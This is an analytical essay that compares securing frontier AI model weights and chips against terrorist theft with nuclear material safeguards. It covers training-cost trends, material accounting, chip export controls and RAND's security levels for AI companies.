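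Like the framework for weights, the study sets out five levels of protection, each matched to a class of attacker. The weakest attacker is a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion. Well-resourced terrorist organisations fall in the middle class, along with criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Defending against that class requires formally classifying documents, separating projects and monitoring staff, which the researchers think a company could probably do while still operating like a company. The fifth level could mean no remote work, restricted travel and living on site, conditions similar to those in the closed cities of the Soviet weapons complex. It would also hinder research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from projects that this level would keep apart.

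A terrorist group would gain much less from stolen know-how than from stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone with the weight file can run the model at once, while a training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. They make an exception for techniques applied after the main training, such as further training on a small set of examples, which are cheap and could let a small team strengthen a model that anyone can download. Other know-how looks like a lower priority than weights for protection against terrorists, although a company that fears a rival state might rank the two differently.

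Know-how still affects how long guarding weights is worthwhile, because it spreads to companies and universities and makes training cheaper for everyone.

### Does a dangerous model need a state's resources?

Guarding weights makes sense only while a group cannot train an equivalent model. The barrier with uranium was that producing it took a state's resources, and frontier AI companies now spend on a similar scale. *The price of the frontier*, by Dror Poleg, charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs. The most expensive run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and now costs hundreds of millions, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. A single run is also a small part of what a company spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion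 on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

Most of those paying these bills are companies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. This hardly matters for protection against terrorists, since a group that cannot match a government's spending cannot match Google's either.

A group needs only a model good enough for its purpose, not the best one available, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an early example. In 2017, training a program to sort the photographs in a standard test collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, a 200-fold fall in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. The paper calls this the "access effect". The same improvements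 let the biggest spenders reach higher levels than before, so the frontier moves further from small actors even as the models behind it become cheaper to train.

### How fast the cost falls

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three of the lower estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold, and an analysis of the prices of open models gave about 3-fold. The Epoch figure covers models from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out the later rounds of training.

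A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with compute lower by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6. The result is sensitive to k, which they could measure only on three generations of Meta's Llama models. One generation gives 4 times a year and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

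The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The paper directly estimates how quickly others catch up, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of twelve levels of ability, it tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach that level and draws a line through the successive records. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by about 60 in a weighted average. Individual lines range from a factor of 2 to nearly 30,000, and several rest on only two or three models, so the method is fragile.

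A critic on LessWrong, where the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared, objected that two wastefully trained models drove the result. The MIRI researcher removed both and got estimates of 44× and 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Two other objections remained. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is, and newer models do more of their computation while answering, which moves some of it out of training. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. The researcher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

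Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an interval from 2 to 50. Its author contributed to some of the estimates and acknowledges their weakness. He reports a criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers found.

For a terrorist group, the rate of catching up is the relevant one, which favours the higher estimates. But part of that rate comes from training new models on the answers of stronger ones, which works only if a stronger model already exists and the newcomer can get its answers. Another part may be out of reach for groups with small budgets. In experiments described in the newsletter, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an older design to get the same result at a small scale, and 26 times less at 30 times that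 scale. If most improvements behave like this, a group with little compute would benefit less than a large company. However, the experiments were tiny by today's standards, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at the size of real training runs.

### An illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $500 million today and that a group can spend $1 million. The cost has to fall 500-fold before the group can train the model. If it falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 500 / ln r years. The last column repeats the calculation for a group with $10 million.

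| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 times | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 1.0 |

How fast the cost falls matters more than the starting cost. If it falls 16-fold each year, a model that cost $5 billion instead of $500 million would stay unaffordable for only ten months longer.

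The estimates of 3 to 60 measure compute, but chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that their cost falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With a threefold annual gain from better methods, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so the $1 million group waits 4.6 years instead of 5.7.

However, the table counts only the final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of its V3 model, but that excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A group with exactly $1 million would need someone else's training recipe, a prepared set of training data and engineers who could get it right the first time. The waiting times are therefore too short for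 a group working alone, and the size of the error depends on how much of the recipe others have published.

### Why uranium stayed difficult

No comparable fall has happened with uranium, and Bunn judged that terrorist groups still could not enrich it more than sixty years after the Manhattan Project. Much of the reason is physical. The amount of separation work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium depends only on the share of U-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. Centrifuges made that work cheaper because they use far less electricity than the gaseous diffusion plants they replaced, and they helped Pakistan, among others, to enrich uranium for weapons. But no invention reduces the amount of work. Cheaper chips are like better centrifuges, but enrichment has no equivalent of better training methods, which reduce the number of calculations needed for the same ability.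 An equivalent would let a plant make the same weapon-grade uranium each year with a third of the separation work it needed the year before.

The threshold for highly enriched uranium stays at 20 percent, but any rule that defines dangerous models by their training compute will go out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later. An inspector looking only for clusters of 10,000 chips would have missed the later training run.

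### The general-purpose objection

Some critics think nuclear material is the wrong comparison for AI. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear controls work because peaceful and military uses diverge at an identifiable point, the production of bomb material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries based on that distinction. AI has no such point, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and nothing in the model marks one use as civilian.

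The line between civilian and military nuclear material is not perfectly clear, since civilian research reactors have used highly enriched uranium and some countries separate plutonium for reactor fuel. But inspectors can measure enrichment and get the same answer, while nobody can measure whether an AI model is military.

The commentators in AI Frontiers add that even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas an AI model is useful in proportion to how well it performs. They also doubt that a few countries can withhold advanced chips for long. If free models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the frontier achieves little.

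Both articles are mainly about the spread of AI among countries and companies, and the alternatives they propose are aimed at those actors. Klyman and Piliero want agreements on conduct, like the US-Soviet agreement that warships keep a safe distance from each other, and risk assessments before companies release models. The AI Frontiers commentators prefer to build on existing bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Such measures could restrain governments and firms, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo would not sign an agreement or submit its plans to a regulator.

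A defender of guarding can reply that it requires only picking out and protecting the few models that would seriously help someone planning mass killing, not drawing a line between civilian and military AI. The rest of the industry could carry on, as nuclear power stations did. Customers could still use even the guarded models, because they need the answers and not the weights. Anthropic made this kind of selection when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise leave each company to decide how much protection each insight deserves.

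The reply answers the claim that AI is too widely useful to guard, but it is weaker against the point that AI's value is continuous, because someone has to judge how much help is too much, and that judgement can become outdated. Techniques applied after the main training can greatly improve a model. In the Epoch AI newsletter's table of estimates, a single technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A company could test a model, find it harmless, and learn a year later that a cheap addition had made it dangerous. Cautious developers would therefore have to guard some models that had not yet shown any dangerous ability.

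Unlike uranium, a model can also stop being worth guarding. Once groups can download or cheaply train an equivalent, guarding the original no longer keeps its capabilities from them, and the money would be better spent protecting its successor.

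## Counting and tracking weights and chips

To tell whether anything it guards is missing, a government or company needs a record of how much there should be and where it is. Soviet plants kept poor records, and part of the American work in Russia was helping to build proper ones. This method, called nuclear material accounting, is like a shop's yearly stocktaking. It works fairly well for chips but fails for model weights.

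### The material balance

A nuclear plant divides its site into areas and closes the books on each one at intervals, usually once a year. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines the result as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount staff measured at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount they measure at the end. The part in brackets is the amount on the books, and MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790, the books show 60. If staff then find only 52, the MUF is 8 kilograms.

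The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for normal losses in processing. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of U-235 for highly enriched uranium. Because the uranium figure is for U-235 alone, it corresponds to 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment, or about 28 kilograms at 90 percent.

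When material comes as separate items, such as fuel rods, staff can count them, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Staff could count all the small fuel discs at Obninsk, though this was tedious. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because staff have to weigh and sample them, and every measurement has some error. A small MUF is therefore normal, and sometimes the plant seems to have gained material.

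The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent in the balance of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. For the plant that received 800 kilograms, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, so the missing 8 kilograms could be a bomb's worth of stolen plutonium or an ordinary measurement error.

Statistics make this worse than it first looks, because the 1 percent is a standard deviation and not an upper limit. If the plant wants no more than one false alarm in twenty stocktakings, it has to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations, about 13 kilograms. A real theft of 8 kilograms would then raise the alarm only about one time in four. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss a plant could expect to detect:

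E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium passing through the plant between inventories. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645. The first 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the second ensures the alarm catches 95 percent of real losses. For the 800-kilogram plant, E is 26 kilograms, more than three significant quantities.

Commercial plants are much bigger. Lyman reports a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller's result implies that this fuel would contain about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. With annual stocktaking, E came to 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly stocktaking at the same percentage error would reduce E to about 20 kilograms, which is still more than two significant quantities,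 and staff would have to clear the equipment every time.

### Discrepancies in practice

At a fuel factory in Tokai, also in Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so even a reading of 69 kilograms would not have let the IAEA rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on the work and by November 1996 had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms.

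A 2005 leak at the British Thorp plant shows that accounting can detect losses, but slowly. Liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium escaped from a pipe for about eight months before anyone noticed, although the operator had claimed four years earlier that it could track its plutonium in close to real time. According to Lyman, the accounting staff gave the first warning because several safety instruments were not working.

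These delays matter because the IAEA wants to learn of a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. For fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect a loss within a month, since it estimates that making the finished metal parts would take days or weeks.

Accounting for bulk material can show that nobody has taken a very large amount, but it can't rule out that someone has taken enough for a bomb. Plants and inspectors partly make up for this by sealing containers and putting cameras in the rooms. The IAEA checks whether governments are diverting material, and each state is responsible for protecting its material from thieves. Lyman argues that better accounting would help with both.

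### Thefts that come to light

Incidents reported to the IAEA's database offer a second check on accounting records. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Of these, 359, or nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 68 percent probably were not. For the remaining 24 percent, the reports contained too little information to tell, so the true share could be from 8 to 32 percent. IAEA (2025) figures show 147 incidents in 2024, of which three were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use and 21 were undetermined.

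The database lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts. According to Nuclear Engineering International, almost 55 percent of them, about 400, happened during authorised transport. In 59 percent of those cases, about 240, nobody has recovered the material. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the transport share at nearly 70 percent over the past decade.

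These totals are a poor measure of missing bomb material, because the database also covers radioisotopes and contaminated material. Bunn counted only about 18 confirmed thefts and losses of plutonium and highly enriched uranium worldwide. Reporting is also voluntary, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, so a country with no recorded incidents may have good security or may not have reported any.

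A seizure proves that somebody's security failed, and it gives laboratories a sample that may help them trace where the material came from. But, as with the Soviet material, it doesn't show how many thefts succeeded. Physics Today reports that the yearly number of incidents rose for about fifteen years and has fluctuated since 2007. The change could be due to better guarding, but it could also be due to changes in police work or in states' willingness to report.

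### Why the balance closes after a copy

Suppose a developer holds one copy of a model's weights, so PB is 1. A thief copies the file. The developer has recorded no copies coming in or going out, so X and Y are zero. At the next stocktaking the developer finds its copy where it should be, so PE is 1 and the MUF is zero. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, would confirm that the file is unchanged. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes putting a dummy in place of the missing item, but a thief who copies weights doesn't need one because the original is still there.

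This equation could show copying only as a surplus. If the register lists five copies and a search finds six, someone has made one without permission. A developer can search its own machines for extra copies, though a search by checksum would miss a compressed or retrained version, since changing a single number changes the checksum. The developer cannot search the thief's machine, where the copy that matters most will be.

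Detection therefore has to rely on access logs, which record which account read the weights, from which machine and when, and on monitoring data that leaves the building. An access log is closer to a camera on the door of a nuclear storeroom than to a count of the material inside. Every server that starts running the model has to load the weights, so normal start-ups can cause false alarms and a theft may look like another start-up. If the thief is an insider, the log shows an authorised person doing something they are allowed to do.

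Outbound traffic may be more revealing, because the file is so large. A terabyte is as much data as 250 million chatbot replies of four kilobytes each, so some developers limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. But the warning has to come quickly. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second can send a terabyte in about 22 hours. The thief can then load the file straight away, with no metal to cast, so an alarm that met the IAEA's one-month goal would be far too late.

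### What a developer can still count

A developer can keep an accurate register of the authorised copies of its weights, the sites that hold them, the cloud companies that host them and the people who can read them. These counts would not reveal a theft, but together they show how many opportunities there are for one.

The number of sites matters more for weights than for uranium. If a state divides 100 kilograms of uranium equally among ten buildings, a thief who breaks into one gets 10 kilograms, but a thief who breaks into one of ten data centres that each hold a copy of a model gets the whole model. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance a year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one of ten sites loses them in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. Each new site may also bring in another company's administrators, whom the developer did not hire and may not be able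 to screen.

When one nuclear plant ships material to another, inspectors can compare the fall in the first plant's stock with the rise in the second's. This check doesn't work for AI weights, because a developer that sends weights to a cloud company keeps its own copy. Deletion is also hard to check, because the host can show that it has erased a particular file but not that nobody copied it first.

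A delivery to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows how physical security can help protect model weights. Keating (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models, for a supercomputer called Venado. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Keating wrote for Vox after visiting the laboratory, describes the delivery, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces the passage.

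Sending the file this way kept it off the internet, and armed guards made sense because most reported thefts of radioactive material happen during transport. The recipient of a case of uranium can weigh it to confirm that nobody took any on the way, but a drive can be copied without changing any of the numbers on it. So the recipient of the file had to rely on the locks and on someone having watched the cases throughout.

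After the delivery, OpenAI still had the model, and the register gained a site, a host and the laboratory's administrators. In Keating's account, researchers first used the system for a wide range of science, and in August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research. In a statement dated 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the move took place "earlier this year" and described Venado as a shared resource for several laboratories. If Keating's dates are right, the weights spent about three months on a less restricted machine, where the security of the network mattered more than the briefcases.

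### Licences for chips

Chips, like fuel rods, are separate objects that can be counted one by one, so the books for a warehouse should balance exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories of high-end chips, and check that owners who report scrapping old ones have done so. The last check verifies Y, the removals term in the balance equation, because a smuggler could report a working chip as scrap.

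The main tool today is the export licence. American law gives the Commerce Department broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department has used this authority mainly against China, so most of the evidence on how well chip controls work comes from very wealthy companies.

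In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of the best chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chip company. 80,000 Hours recounts that Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Licences for chip shipments do not cover companies that rent chips abroad. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese firms had been renting chips. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a rule that took effect two days later. It requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including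 China. An operator can also need a licence to start using covered chips it already owns for such a customer.

### Checking where the chips are

A licence controls the first sale of a chip, but the buyer can then pass it on. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to close this gap. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion.

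According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill would accept verification by site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or a system in which the chip signals its position when it connects to a network. A trusted server could check such a signal by timing the chip's reply. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Software can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method would show that a chip is still near its approved site, and a chip's failure to answer would at least be a reason to investigate.

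The industry has disagreed about whether this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. His account is weak evidence by itself, because they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. But the company already had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can tell which country a chip is in. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

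Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act by early December 2026 but had not yet done so. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before approving certain exports to China, so that lawmakers could block them. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license the renting of chips from abroad, but that bill was not among the three cleared for the defence bill.

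If the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will help officials find a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence to operate before connecting.

### What the smuggling cases show

American prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions three people charged in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, and a November 2025 indictment over a route through Thailand and Malaysia. 80,000 Hours describes another case, in which a network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips.

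Nvidia says the diversion that the authorities and the press have found is "a drop in the ocean" next to China's existing capacity. But prosecutions, like uranium seizures, cover only the smugglers who failed. Trade figures are better evidence because they also include shipments that nobody stopped. After Malaysia began to require export permits, under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries or gone unrecorded, but the size of the fall suggests that permit rules can stop a good deal of traffic when a government enforces them.

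80,000 Hours thinks renting chips is a bigger channel than smuggling them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where their company had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. A customs officer looking for smuggled chips would have found none, even though the engineers would have been carrying a valuable model file.

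### What chip control denies

A terrorist group with stolen weights needs far less hardware than those engineers did. The main requirement is memory, because a model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the whole model and leave 128 gigabytes for the text it is processing.

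Developers often store two bytes per parameter, and users can compress a model to one or even half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. Larger models need proportionally more chips. The table counts only the memory that the weights occupy.

| Parameters | Bytes each | Size of file | H200 chips needed | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 4 | 1 |
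| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 8 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 15 | 2 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5 TB | 36 | 5 |

Training a frontier model on 20,000 chips, by contrast, takes 2,500 servers running in one place for months. The purchase, the building and the power supply are all hard to hide. Serving millions of customers also takes many chips. Chip control can therefore keep a group from training its own frontier model or running a stolen one on a mass scale, but it can't keep a few people from using a stolen one.

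For the chip controller, the significant quantity depends on what the group wants to do. Suppose a register covers a million chips and 1 percent of them are missing. Those 10,000 chips would make 1,250 servers, each able to run the trillion-parameter model. Training would require bringing thousands of the chips together and connecting them. A register with a 1 percent error might therefore be good enough to reveal a large secret training project, at least until training requires fewer chips, but it would be useless for finding one stolen server.

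Instead of stealing a server, the group could buy one legally through a front company in a country that faces no restrictions, and a location check would show the chips where they should be. It could also rent one, which would create a customer record that a cloud company or the police could examine. But a private customer running a large model looks much the same whether it downloaded the weights legally or stole them.

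## Protecting the places where weights are kept

A determined thief can break into any storeroom given enough time, so designers of nuclear sites estimate when the guards will learn of a break-in, how long the remaining barriers will delay the intruder, and how long an armed team will take to arrive. If the remaining barriers hold for ten minutes after the alarm sounds and the team needs five, the team arrives in time to prevent the theft, but without the alarm the same barriers would only delay it.

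The plan also needs an assumed attacker, which nuclear agencies call the design basis threat. It specifies how many intruders a site must be able to defeat, what weapons and training they have, and whether an insider is helping them. The US Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons sites, keeps the details of its version secret. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the department took until May 2003 to issue a stronger version, and a year later GAO doubted that all the sites would meet it by the department's 2006 deadline.

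### Upgrades at former Soviet sites

American teams usually improved security at a Russian building in two stages. In the first, they bricked up windows, hung stronger doors, set heavy concrete blocks on top of stored material and had the site adopt a rule that nobody enters a storeroom alone. In the second, they added cameras, motion sensors, a central alarm station, a computerised inventory, and radiation detectors at the gates to catch anyone carrying material out. Staff also put seals on containers. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened the container, and an intact one saves staff from measuring the contents again, but a seal doesn't stop anyone from opening it.

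The two-person rule is inexpensive and helps a lot against insiders, because it forces a thief to recruit an accomplice. If one employee in a thousand would steal given the chance, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be thieves about one time in a million. The real risk is higher, because friends ask to work together and a thief chooses a partner carefully.

The work was slow. GAO reported that by February 2001, about seven years after it began, the Energy Department had finished security systems for 86 of the 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material it considered at risk in Russia, or 14 percent. Partly finished systems covered another 106 tonnes. One reason was that Russia would not let Americans into many of the buildings. By the end of fiscal year 2006, the Energy and Defense departments had spent about $2.2 billion on sites holding material or warheads in Russia and other countries.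 The Energy Department counted 175 buildings as secure at that point, but GAO objected that some of them had received only the first stage of upgrades.

Reducing the number of buildings saves more than improving each one. A guard post staffed round the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time guards even without allowing for leave. Ten buildings with two posts each need at least 84 guards, while one building with four posts needs 17. To consolidate its own material, the US Energy Department built a single store for highly enriched uranium at its Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and by 2012 had moved the bomb-grade material that needed the heaviest guard out of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. GAO found in 2010 that consolidation in Russia had made limited progress.

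### How guarded sites failed

Employees carried out the best-known thefts of the 1990s, before the upgrades. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium during 1992, a little at a time. His thefts fell within the processing losses that the plant's accounts allowed for. Police found the uranium by accident after arresting him with neighbours suspected of stealing batteries. In November 1993 a naval officer entered a fuel store in Murmansk through a gap in the fence and left with reactor fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. The military prosecutor in the case said that "potatoes were guarded better". The guards discovered the theft because the officer had left the door open.

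New equipment would have made both thefts harder. But at upgraded Russian sites, GAO auditors found a gate to a central store of nuclear material open and unattended, and guards who didn't react when visitors set off the metal detectors. During Russia's financial crisis of 1998, according to Bunn, unpaid electricity bills led to power cuts that shut down the alarms at some sites, and some guards left their posts to look for food. Bunn also described guards who patrolled without ammunition and staff who propped security doors open for convenience.

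The most embarrassing failure happened at Y-12, and poverty doesn't explain it. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the uranium store, which had opened two years earlier and cost $549 million. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and beat on it with hammers.

The Energy Department's inspector general found that the sensors had worked. Guards were so used to false alarms that they responded slowly, and a camera that should have shown them the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. One contractor employed the guards and another was responsible for the equipment, so neither was accountable for the whole system. The three activists, who carried hammers, never got inside the building and were a far smaller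 threat than the site was supposed to defeat. Well-armed thieves with a plan would have gained most of the time that the fences were meant to give the guards.

Tests did not reveal how weak the site was, partly because the guards could prepare for them. The inspector general had reported in 2004 that Y-12 guards saw the scenarios for a 2003 mock attack in advance, which made the results unreliable.

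### RAND's five levels

No government has written a design basis threat for AI companies. The nearest substitute comes from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These fall into nine categories, which range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The researchers also defined five grades of attacker and had the specialists score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each grade of attacker would be to succeed with each method. Most of the methods have precedents in real attacks on other organisations.

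The five security levels match five grades of attacker, so a site at SL3 should stop attackers of the third grade and any weaker ones. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits, logs, current software, a cloud provider's ordinary protection |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, guarded data centres |
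| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders | Few people with access, a restricted interface to the weights, constant monitoring, serious test attacks |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

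SL2 is mostly good commercial practice applied everywhere. It also starts a consolidation like the one at nuclear sites by moving the copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

SL3 is the level that matters for terrorist groups. The company has to assume that the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a job there or knowledge of a flaw that the software's maker hasn't found. The company reduces the number of people who may touch the weights, and gives them software that lets them use the weights but not copy the file. Sensitive steps need more than one person's approval, as in a uranium store. RAND grouped terrorists with disgruntled employees because defending against either costs about the same, even though some of the measures differ.

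At SL4 the company enforces the important rules in hardware instead of trusting ordinary software. Confidential computing, for example, keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, even while a model is running. Almost all the specialists thought this an important next step, though it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. Because an agency may know of many software flaws that no one else has found, RAND asks for four independent layers of defence at SL4, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5.

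The table estimates how much extra layers help, assuming that each layer on its own stops 70 percent of the attacks that reach it. The last column adds a 1 percent chance that a single fault, such as a corrupt administrator with rights over all the layers, lets the attacker through all of them at once.

| Layers | Attacks that get through | With a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
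| 8 | 0.007% | 1.0% |

When layers of security share a fault, going from four layers to eight cuts losses by less than half. Without the shared fault, it would cut them by a factor of more than 100. Y-12 had fences, sensors, cameras, guards and a thick wall, but inattention and poor upkeep had weakened several of them at once. An AI company has the same problem if it buys eight security products and one overworked team maintains them all.

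RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Even the best network defences won't stop someone from stealing a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected machine.

The specialists agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others considered neither feasible nor necessary. RAND describes its levels as information for security teams, not as a standard that anyone can certify, so any claim that a company "is at SL3" is a judgement.

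### What has to start years ahead

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching Security Level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants American AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. It aims to give companies the option of switching to SL5 within about six months of deciding that they need to. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it predicts that on the default path AI will automate much of its own research before anyone reaches SL5.

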